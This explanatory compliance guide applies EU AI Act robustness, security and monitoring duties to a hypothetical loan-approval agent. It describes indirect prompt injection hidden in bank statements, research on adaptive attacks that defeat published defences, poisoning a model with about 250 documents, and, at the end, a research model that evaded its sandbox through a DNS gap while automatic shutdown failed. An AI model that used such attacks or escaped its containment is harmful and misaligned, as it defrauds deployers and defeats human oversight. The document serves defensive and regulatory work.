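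Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent doesn't need to be as reliable when a person reviews its output before it takes effect. The lender can't use this as a reason to lower its reliability requirement while its loan officers miss 90% of the agent's mistakes.

### A guarantee for small changes

Tests check a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a formal guarantee covers every input within a defined range. The methods in Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 can produce a proof or a counterexample, or they can be inconclusive.

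Randomised smoothing is a related technique that gives a guarantee for a classifier, which is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. The loan agent's document sorter is one example. The software makes many copies of a scanned page, adds random noise to every pixel and has the sorter classify each copy. The most frequent answer wins. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*₁, and every other answer has a probability of at most *p*₂. The winner then stays the same for any change to the page smaller than the certified radius *R*:

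*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With noise of 0.25:

*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.0032 would reach the radius. That is less than one step between the 256 shades of a greyscale image, so a thumb's shadow would far exceed the radius. The two probabilities are estimated by repeated sampling, so the guarantee holds only at a certain confidence level.

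Such a guarantee provides little assurance about an agent built on a language model. Unlike a slight change in pixel brightness, a small edit to text can change its meaning completely. Removing "not" reverses a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. The agent also produces free text over several steps and calls outside tools, so it has no short list of answers to vote on. Even for the document sorter, the guarantee covers one page at a time and shows only that the answer is stable, so a sorter that consistently mistakes a tax return for a payslip could have a large certified radius.

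Proofs are more useful for the agent's simpler parts. If a fixed rule turns the extracted figures into a recommendation, the company could prove that a higher income never changes an approval into a refusal, other things being equal. It would still have to test whether the model extracts the right income.

### How a passing result can mislead

A test may not resemble real use. The software company might test on 2,000 clean scans from the lender's archive, while most new applicants send photographs. The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing those tasks raised the models' measured accuracy significantly.

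An average can hide a group for which the agent works badly. Suppose the agent misreads 20 of 2,000 returns, an error rate of 1%, but 15 of the 20 are among the 100 foreign tax forms:

| Returns | Tested | Misread | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic forms | 1,900 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Foreign forms | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 68.62% of retail tasks but 8.30% of car-insurance tasks. To claim a rate below 1% for foreign forms, the company would need to test at least 299 of them, no matter how many domestic forms it tested.

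The company could also choose the threshold after seeing the result, or keep testing until the agent passes. AESIA advises providers to improve the system and repeat the process until it reaches the robustness goal. That makes sense during development but not for the final test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of processing 299 returns without an error. If the company ran ten such tests on fresh returns without improving the agent, the agent would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

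The company should withhold a final test set of returns from the developers and report every attempt at the final test. It can also send a hash of the written requirement to a timestamp authority before testing begins, so an auditor can check that the threshold was set before the result was known.

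## Setting and testing security requirements

When applicants photograph their tax returns, errors happen by chance, so if the agent misreads 1% of the photographs, about one applicant in a hundred is affected. But a fraudster who can work out which documents the agent misreads will send only those, and the agent will fail every time. A security requirement therefore has to describe the attacker as well as the disturbance.

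### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5), as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

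A loan applicant who hides text in her bank statement is probably an unauthorised third party under the paragraph, because the lender authorised her to supply documents but not to give the agent instructions. A loan officer who helps a friend cheat is a harder case, but the software company should still include him in its analysis.

The paragraph also covers attacks that harm only the lender, because the attacker has still altered an output. A fraudulent approval, for example, costs the lender money without interfering with anyone's rights, so it would hardly figure in the Article 9 risk analysis.

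*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental and deliberate disturbances. If a supplier advertises "adversarial robustness", which concerns deliberate disturbances, the software company should file the results under security.

### The procedure in the draft standard

The draft standard for this paragraph, prEN 18282, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. If it takes legal effect as quickly as EN 18286 did, it will provide a presumption of conformity from about mid-April 2027, more than seven months before Article 15 applies to the loan agent.

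CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* deals only with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves servers, networks and passwords to ordinary cybersecurity standards. For the loan agent, the procedure could go like this:

1. **Circumstances.** The agent accepts files from strangers over the internet, and its recommendations affect who gets money.
2. **Assets.** These include the agent's instructions, the document sorter and its training set, applicants' files and the connection to the credit bureau.
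3. **Vulnerabilities.** The language model receives its instructions and the applicant's documents as text, and can mistake one for the other.
4. **Threats.** A fraudster could exploit this to get a loan, or a thief could use it to obtain other people's data.
5. **Risks.** The company decides which threats matter and adds them to its existing risk management file.
6. **Measures.** It chooses protections for each type of attack.
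7. **Tests.** It tests resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and has a red team, people who play the attacker, try combinations. It states what the attackers know and sets acceptance criteria.
8. **Documentation.** It records all of this and tells the lender what it needs to know in the instructions for use.

The draft includes the AI Act's definition of risk and a separate definition of cybersecurity risk, which covers loss or disruption from an incident and mentions harm to an organisation in a note. If applicants' bank statements could leak, the software company should still assess the harm to the applicants as well as its own losses.

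### Types of attack and measure

CEN's drafters define the attacks listed in Article 15(5) roughly as follows:

- **Data poisoning** means manipulating the data that a model learns from. The draft also includes data that a system retrieves while running, so a corrupted credit-bureau record could count.
- **Model poisoning** means manipulating the model itself, its training process or a ready-made component.
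- **Evasion** means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice.
- **Confidentiality attacks** extract information about the training data, the model or its instructions, sometimes by studying many of its answers.
- **Model flaws** are weaknesses in design or configuration that an attacker could exploit. They exist whether or not anyone attacks.

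Article 15(5) doesn't mention prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a system instructions that work against its intended use. Under the draft, it is direct if the attacker addresses the system and indirect if the instructions are in data that the system reads later. Instructions hidden in a bank statement are an example of indirect prompt injection, and they fit the Act's description of inputs designed to make a model err.

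Using all five kinds of measure against this hidden text could mean:

| Measure | Example for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The agent turns each page into an image and reads only what a person could see |
| Detect | Separate software compares the visible text with all the text in the file |
| Respond | If they differ, the agent stops and a person assesses the application from the beginning |
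| Resolve | The company fixes the weakness and searches the logs for earlier applications with similar text |
| Control | Whatever the model writes, the agent cannot approve a loan or open another applicant's file |

The first two would not stop an instruction written in plain view, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can do.

### ETSI and NIST guidance

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). It applies to systems intended for real use, whether or not they are high-risk, but not to those that academics build only for research. It covers the lifecycle from design to end of life, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security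 requirements for AI* lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks the standard addresses.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, last revised in March 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks rather than a set of requirements. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. It covers generative models separately and gives prompt injection its own category.

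| Document | Use for the loan agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | The software company's procedure for complying with Article 15(5) | Draft; intended to give a presumption of conformity |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A baseline for all the AI that the lender and the software company use | Published; gives no presumption under the AI Act |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | A checklist of attacks and a shared vocabulary for testers | Published; voluntary |
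| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | Fitting AI into the lender's existing security programme | Draft; voluntary |

Because the final version of prEN 18282 may differ from the draft, the software company could start with the ETSI standard now and organise its evidence under the draft's headings.

### A threat table for the loan agent

The company can summarise its decisions in a table with one row for each threat:

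| Threat | Attacker's knowledge | Measure | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a bank statement (prompt injection) | Knows the design and has practised on the same language model | Read visible text only; let a fixed rule make the recommendation | A red team has ten days and 1,000 attempts | No attempt changes a figure or a recommendation |
| Wrong labels in the sorter's training set (data poisoning) | A contractor who knows the labelling rules | Staff recheck 430 random documents out of 36,000 | Plant 250 wrong labels in a copy of the set | Staff find at least one |
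| An altered open-source component (model poisoning) | Has read all the published code | Check signatures whenever the agent starts | Try to start the agent with 20 altered files | The agent rejects all 20 |
| A scan altered so that the sorter misfiles it (evasion) | Has a copy of the sorter | Check the form's printed title separately | Testers with full access alter 200 scans | At most two get through without a flag |
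| A document that draws out other people's data (confidentiality) | Knows the agent's instructions | Give the agent access to one application at a time | Put invented records in other files and try to extract them | None appears |
| An oversized file that makes the agent skip a check (model flaw) | Sees only the lender's decision | Block any recommendation with a check missing | Send files above every size limit | No recommendation without all the checks |

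The company should usually assume that attackers know more than they probably do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the whole model, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only its answers. A loan applicant sees even less, perhaps a single letter a week later. But she could pay for access to the same language model and practise on it, and a former employee of the software company could know how the rest of the system works.

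### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, under stated conditions, that achieve the attacker's goal. A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
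|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The lender has to count everyone's attempts together. If it allows each person three applications a year, one fraudster has a 3% chance of success, but if 50 fraudsters use all their attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps sending the same document to an agent that always handles it correctly will never succeed. An attacker who practises elsewhere might fail 500 times and send the lender only the version that worked, so the lender would see just one attempt.

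The rate also depends on the attacker's effort. A 1% rate is much better evidence of security if specialists spent a month developing new attacks than if testers copied old ones from a website.

This is why the zero-failure formula from robustness testing is of limited use here. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Showing that would take 5,841 attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to attackers who choose their attacks as the testers do. Fraudsters have good reason to choose differently. It makes more sense to give the red team a fixed amount of time, access and attempts, and to report these with the result.

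### Defences against attackers who adapt

An October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues shows how misleading a low attack success rate can be. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

The original papers on most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with a fixed set of known attacks or with automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to the defence. Their software generated an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and tried again. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

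Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adapted ones. The best of four detectors that screen text for attacks missed 71% of them.

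Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the model calls the same tools again. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and 95% when they did. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped a little, but a provider can't rely on it staying secret.

These percentages don't predict how often fraudsters would beat the loan agent. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests gave them the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take, so their success rates also don't account for those resources. The rates are not comparable between defences either, because the tests differed. But they are strong evidence that a low success rate for known attacks is a poor guide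 to how well a defence would withstand a determined attacker.

On a selected set of scenarios, the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The software company should therefore include people in its red team and tell them how the defences work. It should also check the results by hand, because the models that testers use to score attacks can be fooled too.

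Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most people who try to cheat the lender may well be unsophisticated, so a detector could be worth having as long as the company doesn't rely on it to stop more sophisticated attackers.

### What a supplier's test results cover

AI companies publish safety test results for new models, often in system cards. The software company should check which kind of attack each result covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker in those tests is the user. In the loan agent's case, the software company is the user and the attacker is the author of a document, so a model could resist the first kind of attack but not the second.

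The software company should ask its supplier how many prompt injection attempts the testers made in each scenario, in what share of scenarios at least one worked, and whether the attacks adapted to the defences. It should also ask whether the tested model had safeguards that the version behind the interface lacks. Even with good answers, the company would still need to test the whole agent, because the damage an injection can do depends on the tools and data the agent can reach.

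### How few documents can poison a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. People used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of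 the training text.

They got a similar result when they fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The software company therefore can't protect its document sorter simply by adding clean data.

It can instead check the training set for poisoned documents. If 250 of the 36,000 documents have planted labels, a random check of 430 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But fewer than 250 may be enough to poison a small sorter, since Souly and colleagues studied language models. To have the same chance of finding one of 50 planted documents, staff would have to check about 2,100. They would also have to recognise that the label was wrong.

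The danger for the large language model inside the agent is less certain. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Writing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than approving loans for applicants with a particular employer. The software company can't inspect the supplier's training data in any case, so it has to limit what a poisoned model could do.

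### How fast attackers are improving

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

By December, two models had beaten a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

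The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Users of the public versions could not expect the same results against a well-defended bank. But attackers can also use models that anyone can download, whose safeguards are easier to remove. The institute, which tracks these models, found that in 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on hacking tasks. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute doesn't know whether they will match the leading models' latest jumps in performance.

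The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easiest challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any of the hardest. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

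An intruder on the software company's servers could change the agent's instructions or training data without hiding text in a bank statement or using any other form of prompt injection. The lender therefore also needs to address the ordinary security that prEN 18282 leaves out. Because AI labour is cheap, an attacker who would once have given up after five attempts can now make 100, or 10,000.

The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The institute calls such measures inexact predictors of performance, because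 some quick tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy.

A company that reviewed its threat table every January would have spent most of 2026 working from outdated assumptions. A quarterly review would be more sensible, with an extra one after a result like December's. Each review needn't take long, since the main task is to check whether the "attacker's knowledge" column and the red team's budget are still realistic.

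### Can a requirement mean anything if every defence can fail?

CEN's draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that it gives no guarantee against every attack. This supports part of the objection that a legal duty to be resilient might be impossible to meet, or too vague to enforce, if determined attackers can break nearly every defence. The draft aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

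A provider could abuse that flexibility by installing a filter that stops only well-known attacks and calling it proportionate. The reference to the state of the art would make relying on such a filter alone difficult to defend in December 2027, two years after researchers published findings on how easily similar filters fail.

A requirement can also be meaningful without demanding perfection if it specifies how much attacker effort the system must withstand. Safes, for example, are rated to withstand a skilled team with certain tools for 15 or 30 minutes. Buyers can use these ratings to compare safes, and a laboratory can test whether a safe meets its rating. The loan agent could similarly be required to withstand ten days and 1,000 attempts by a red team that knows its design.

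Limits on what the agent may do are stronger protection because they still work after an attack succeeds. The draft's "control" measures set such limits. The software company can test them without finding a working attack, by replacing the language model with a program that returns the worst outputs the testers can think of. If that program requests another applicant's file, the agent's other software should block the request. If it writes "approve", this should not affect the recommendation, because a fixed rule determines it. These parts are ordinary software, so the company can test them much more thoroughly than a language model and prove some of their properties.

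Even with these limits, a hijacked model could report a false income for the current applicant. Separate software could require the figure to appear on the visible page, but that would not stop someone who forged the whole statement, a fraud that lenders faced long before AI. The loan officer's approval is also a weak limit as long as officers miss 90% of the agent's mistakes.

Limits also make an agent less useful. The loan agent loses little if it can open only one file at a time, because it never needs a second. An assistant that reads and answers a person's email has to handle strangers' text, private information and outgoing messages together, and it can't do its job without all three. For that kind of system, proportionate resilience relies much more on the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

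## Monitoring in use, managing changes and reporting incidents

Before release, the software company can only estimate how the loan agent will behave with real applicants, officers and attackers. Every estimate in its risk management file rests on conditions that may change. After release, the file therefore becomes a list of things to watch:

| Estimate at release | What to watch | Sign of trouble |
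|---|---|---|
| The credit-bureau search returns the wrong record in 0.2% of applications | Mismatches that the identity check catches | Well over 90 a year |
| Fewer than 1% of photographed tax returns produce a wrong income without a flag | A monthly sample that staff read without seeing the agent's figure | Four or more wrong figures in 100 |
| Officers miss at most half of the agent's mistakes | Invented applications with planted mistakes | At least 33 missed out of 50 |
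| Language model 2028-01-20 answers every call | The version in each log entry, and the 20 test documents each morning | A new version, or fewer correct readings |
| Wrong records cause at most two wrongful refusals a year | Complaints, and second reviews of refusals | Four in three months |

The thresholds allow for chance. If the true rate of wrong-record refusals were two a year, the probability of four or more in three months would be less than 0.2%. For an event this rare, the company should investigate every case, even below the threshold.

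### The monitoring duties

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still meets the legal requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Its purpose, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so displaying the data on a dashboard would not be enough if nobody acted on it.

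The provider works from a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before release. For the loan agent, the plan could be the table above with a name, a frequency and a planned response added to each row.

The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for these plans, but the European Parliament and Council removed that power in July 2026 so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements apply to the loan agent. The flexibility is reasonable, since a loan agent and an exam-marking system need different measurements. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans from similar providers, and three months is too short to start collecting data from scratch.

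Article 26(5) requires the lender to monitor the agent according to the instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If the lender has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. A financial institution that follows the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty. The provider still needs the data, so the contract should specify which figures the lender sends and how often.

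The legislators did not directly postpone the duties in Articles 72 and 73, but these duties, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, probably do not cover any system yet. The September 2027 deadline for the guidance suggests that the legislators expected monitoring to start in December 2027 too.

### A limit for overrides

One of the cheapest signals is how often loan officers reject the agent's recommendation. Suppose they normally override 4% of recommendations, or 40 of the 1,000 applications in a week. The number will vary by chance, so the lender needs a limit that normal variation rarely crosses. A common choice is three standard deviations (σ) above the usual rate:

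σ = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.62%

4% + 3 × 0.62% ≈ 5.9%

A week with 59 overrides would trigger an investigation. If nothing had changed, that would happen in only about one week in 400.

Staff should first check that the override count is correct. A software update may have logged some overrides twice, or officers may have started using the override button to request missing papers. Next, staff should look for anything that changed that week, such as the model version, the agent's instructions, a tax form, the lending policy or the team of officers. A stricter lending policy can raise the override rate even if the agent works as before. Staff should then split the overrides by officer, type of applicant and direction of the override, and read a sample of the files.

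The limit works well for sudden, large changes. If the override rate jumped to 8%, the lender would almost certainly notice in the first week, but if it rose to 5%, the weekly figure would cross the limit only about one week in nine.

The overall rate can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 weekly applicants are self-employed, and the override rate in their cases triples to 12%. Total overrides rise from 40 to 48, well below the limit. A separate limit for those 100 applicants would be about 9.9%, so the 12% rate would exceed it.

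More seriously, the signal depends on officers noticing mistakes. Suppose the agent makes ten mistaken recommendations a week and officers again miss 90% of them, as they did in the planted-error test. Only one of the 40 weekly overrides then corrects a mistake, and the other 39 reflect differences of judgement. If the agent's mistakes doubled to 20, overrides would rise only to 41. To reach 59, the agent would have to make 200 mistakes a week, 20 times the usual number.

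The lender should therefore also investigate an unusually low override rate. Three standard deviations below 4% is about 2.1%, so 21 overrides or fewer would be a warning. The agent may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. The lender can tell which by planting mistakes, because it knows the right answers in those cases.

Repayment records show the lender which approved applicants fail to repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find wrongful refusals, the lender has to rely on complaints and on second reviews by staff who have not seen the system's recommendation.

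### When the applications change

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relationship between those inputs and the right answer. Lenders often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index. For each category, they multiply the change in its share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then add the results. If photographs rose from 30% of tax returns to 50%, and scans fell from 70% to 50%:

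0.20 × ln(0.50 / 0.30) + (−0.20) × ln(0.50 / 0.70) ≈ 0.17

By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. A result of 0.17 would be a good reason to test more photographs, although it doesn't show that the agent reads them badly.

The index would not detect a change within a category. If the tax office moved net profit to a different line of an otherwise identical form, the mix of photographs and scans would stay the same, but the agent would start misreading every new return. The monthly sample is more likely to detect this.

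### Which changes are substantial

Most changes after release are deliberate, such as bug fixes, new instructions and new model versions. The company needs to decide which tests to repeat after each one and whether the change counts as a substantial modification. If it does, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment. If the lender makes such a modification, Article 25 makes the lender the provider.

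Changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment don't count. Others count only if they affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose.

| Change | What to retest | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the officer's screen | The screen | No |
| Update an open-source library | Standard tests of the whole agent | Usually not |
| Retrain the document sorter as planned | The sorter, including tests for planted labels | No, if it passes |
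| Switch to a new language model | Accuracy, robustness, security and the officers' miss rate | Depends on the plan and the results |
| Approve small loans without an officer | The whole risk analysis | Yes, unless the original assessment covered it |
| Use the agent for mortgages | The whole risk analysis | Yes, because the assessed purpose was personal loans |

A company often can't know whether a new model affects compliance until it has tested the agent, so it should not skip the tests because it expects no effect. Ten small revisions of the agent's instructions might each pass a quick check, yet together produce an agent quite unlike the one the company assessed. The company should therefore compare each release with the version it originally assessed as well as with the previous release.

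### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed scheme for planned changes. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application, as long as it follows the method set out in the plan. Congress gave the scheme a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024.

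The plan has three parts. Here they are applied to hypothetical software that detects bleeding in brain scans, and to the loan agent:

| Part | Brain-scan software | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Accept images from one more make of scanner | Move to a later version of the same supplier's language model, with the same tools and the same five calls |
| Modification protocol | Retrain on 3,000 scans; test on 500 others; release only if it detects at least 95% of bleeds | Test 299 new photographed returns without an unflagged error; repeat the ten-day red-team test and the planted mistakes |
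| Impact assessment | Retraining could worsen results on older scanners, so test those again | The new model could be better on average but worse on foreign tax forms, so test those separately |

If the brain-scan software detected only 93% of bleeds in the test, the manufacturer could not release the change under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because the plan does not describe it. The FDA's scheme saves time on expected changes, but the manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to change and how it will measure success.

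The AI Act's definition also excludes changes that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment. Article 43 makes this explicit only for systems that continue to learn after release, but the definition is worded more broadly and seems to cover a planned change of model too. The main difference from the American scheme is who approves the plan. Credit-assessment providers normally carry out their own conformity assessment, so the software company would approve its own plan. A vague plan that allowed "model improvements" would therefore not get the kind of review that the FDA carries out. The company should write down the limits and pass marks as if a regulator had to approve them.

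### A new version from the supplier

Suppose the model's supplier announces that it will withdraw version 2028-01-20 in three months and offers a replacement. Better scores on public benchmarks would not show whether the replacement suits the loan agent. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A more persistent model in the loan agent might repeat a failed credit search several times, leaving marks on the applicant's file.

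Under its change plan, the software company could proceed as follows:

1. It runs the tests in the plan, using returns that the developers have never seen.
2. It runs the new version alongside the old one for two weeks, or 2,000 applications. Officers see only the old version's recommendations.
3. Staff read every case in which the two versions disagree. If there are 30, and the new version is right in 21, it is better overall, but the company still has to find out what the other nine applicants have in common.
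4. The lender uses the new version for 10% of applications for a week, then for all of them. It can switch back at any time until the supplier withdraws the old version.

The trial on 10% of applications involves only 100 people, so it would reveal a serious fault but probably not a small one. If the new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the lender needs another way to work, such as having staff read the documents themselves. The company should include that possibility in the plan, because an approaching deadline creates pressure to accept a poor result.

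### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

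| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | National market surveillance authority |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
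| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

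The Article 73 deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it may send an incomplete report first. The deadline can run from the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the lender took ten days to tell the software company, the company might have only five of the 15 days left, so the contract should require the lender to give notice within a day.

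The European Commission issued draft guidance on these duties in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates on which the incident happened, someone detected it, and the company realised it had to report it. Suppose that on 1 March the agent began marking down applicants who had taken maternity leave, the lender noticed on 10 April, and its lawyers recognised unlawful discrimination on 14 April. A cautious company would count its 15 days from 10 April. The authority would also see from the gap since 1 March how slowly the monitoring had worked.

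For the loan agent, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations matter most. According to A&O Shearman, the draft guidance limits the additional reporting for AI in financial services to these breaches, such as discriminatory loan approvals or privacy violations. The maternity-leave fault would qualify, but a single misread tax return probably would not.

The wrong-record searches are harder to classify. They expose a stranger's debts about 100 times a year, and each could be a privacy violation. If every one counted as a serious incident, the company would have to file about two reports a week. Before release, it should ask the authority whether one report can cover a recurring fault.

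### Preserving the evidence

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

If engineers respond to the maternity-leave fault by overwriting the only copy of the agent's instructions, nobody may be able to establish what caused it. Before trying a fix, they can stop the agent, copy its instructions, software and settings, suspend the deletion of logs and ask the supplier to keep the model version available. They can then test changes on the copy. Causal methods such as those Mahale describes depend on altering steps and rerunning them, so investigators need an untouched original for comparison.

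The paragraph restricts investigations, but it is unclear whether it also covers an urgent repair. Switching the agent off protects applicants without changing the evidence, so the lender does not have to resolve that question first. This is practical only if staff can handle 200 applications a day without the agent, or if applicants can wait.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A system can detect a problem quickly and still fail to stop it, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. On 20 September, a research model was working on a search task in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

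The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

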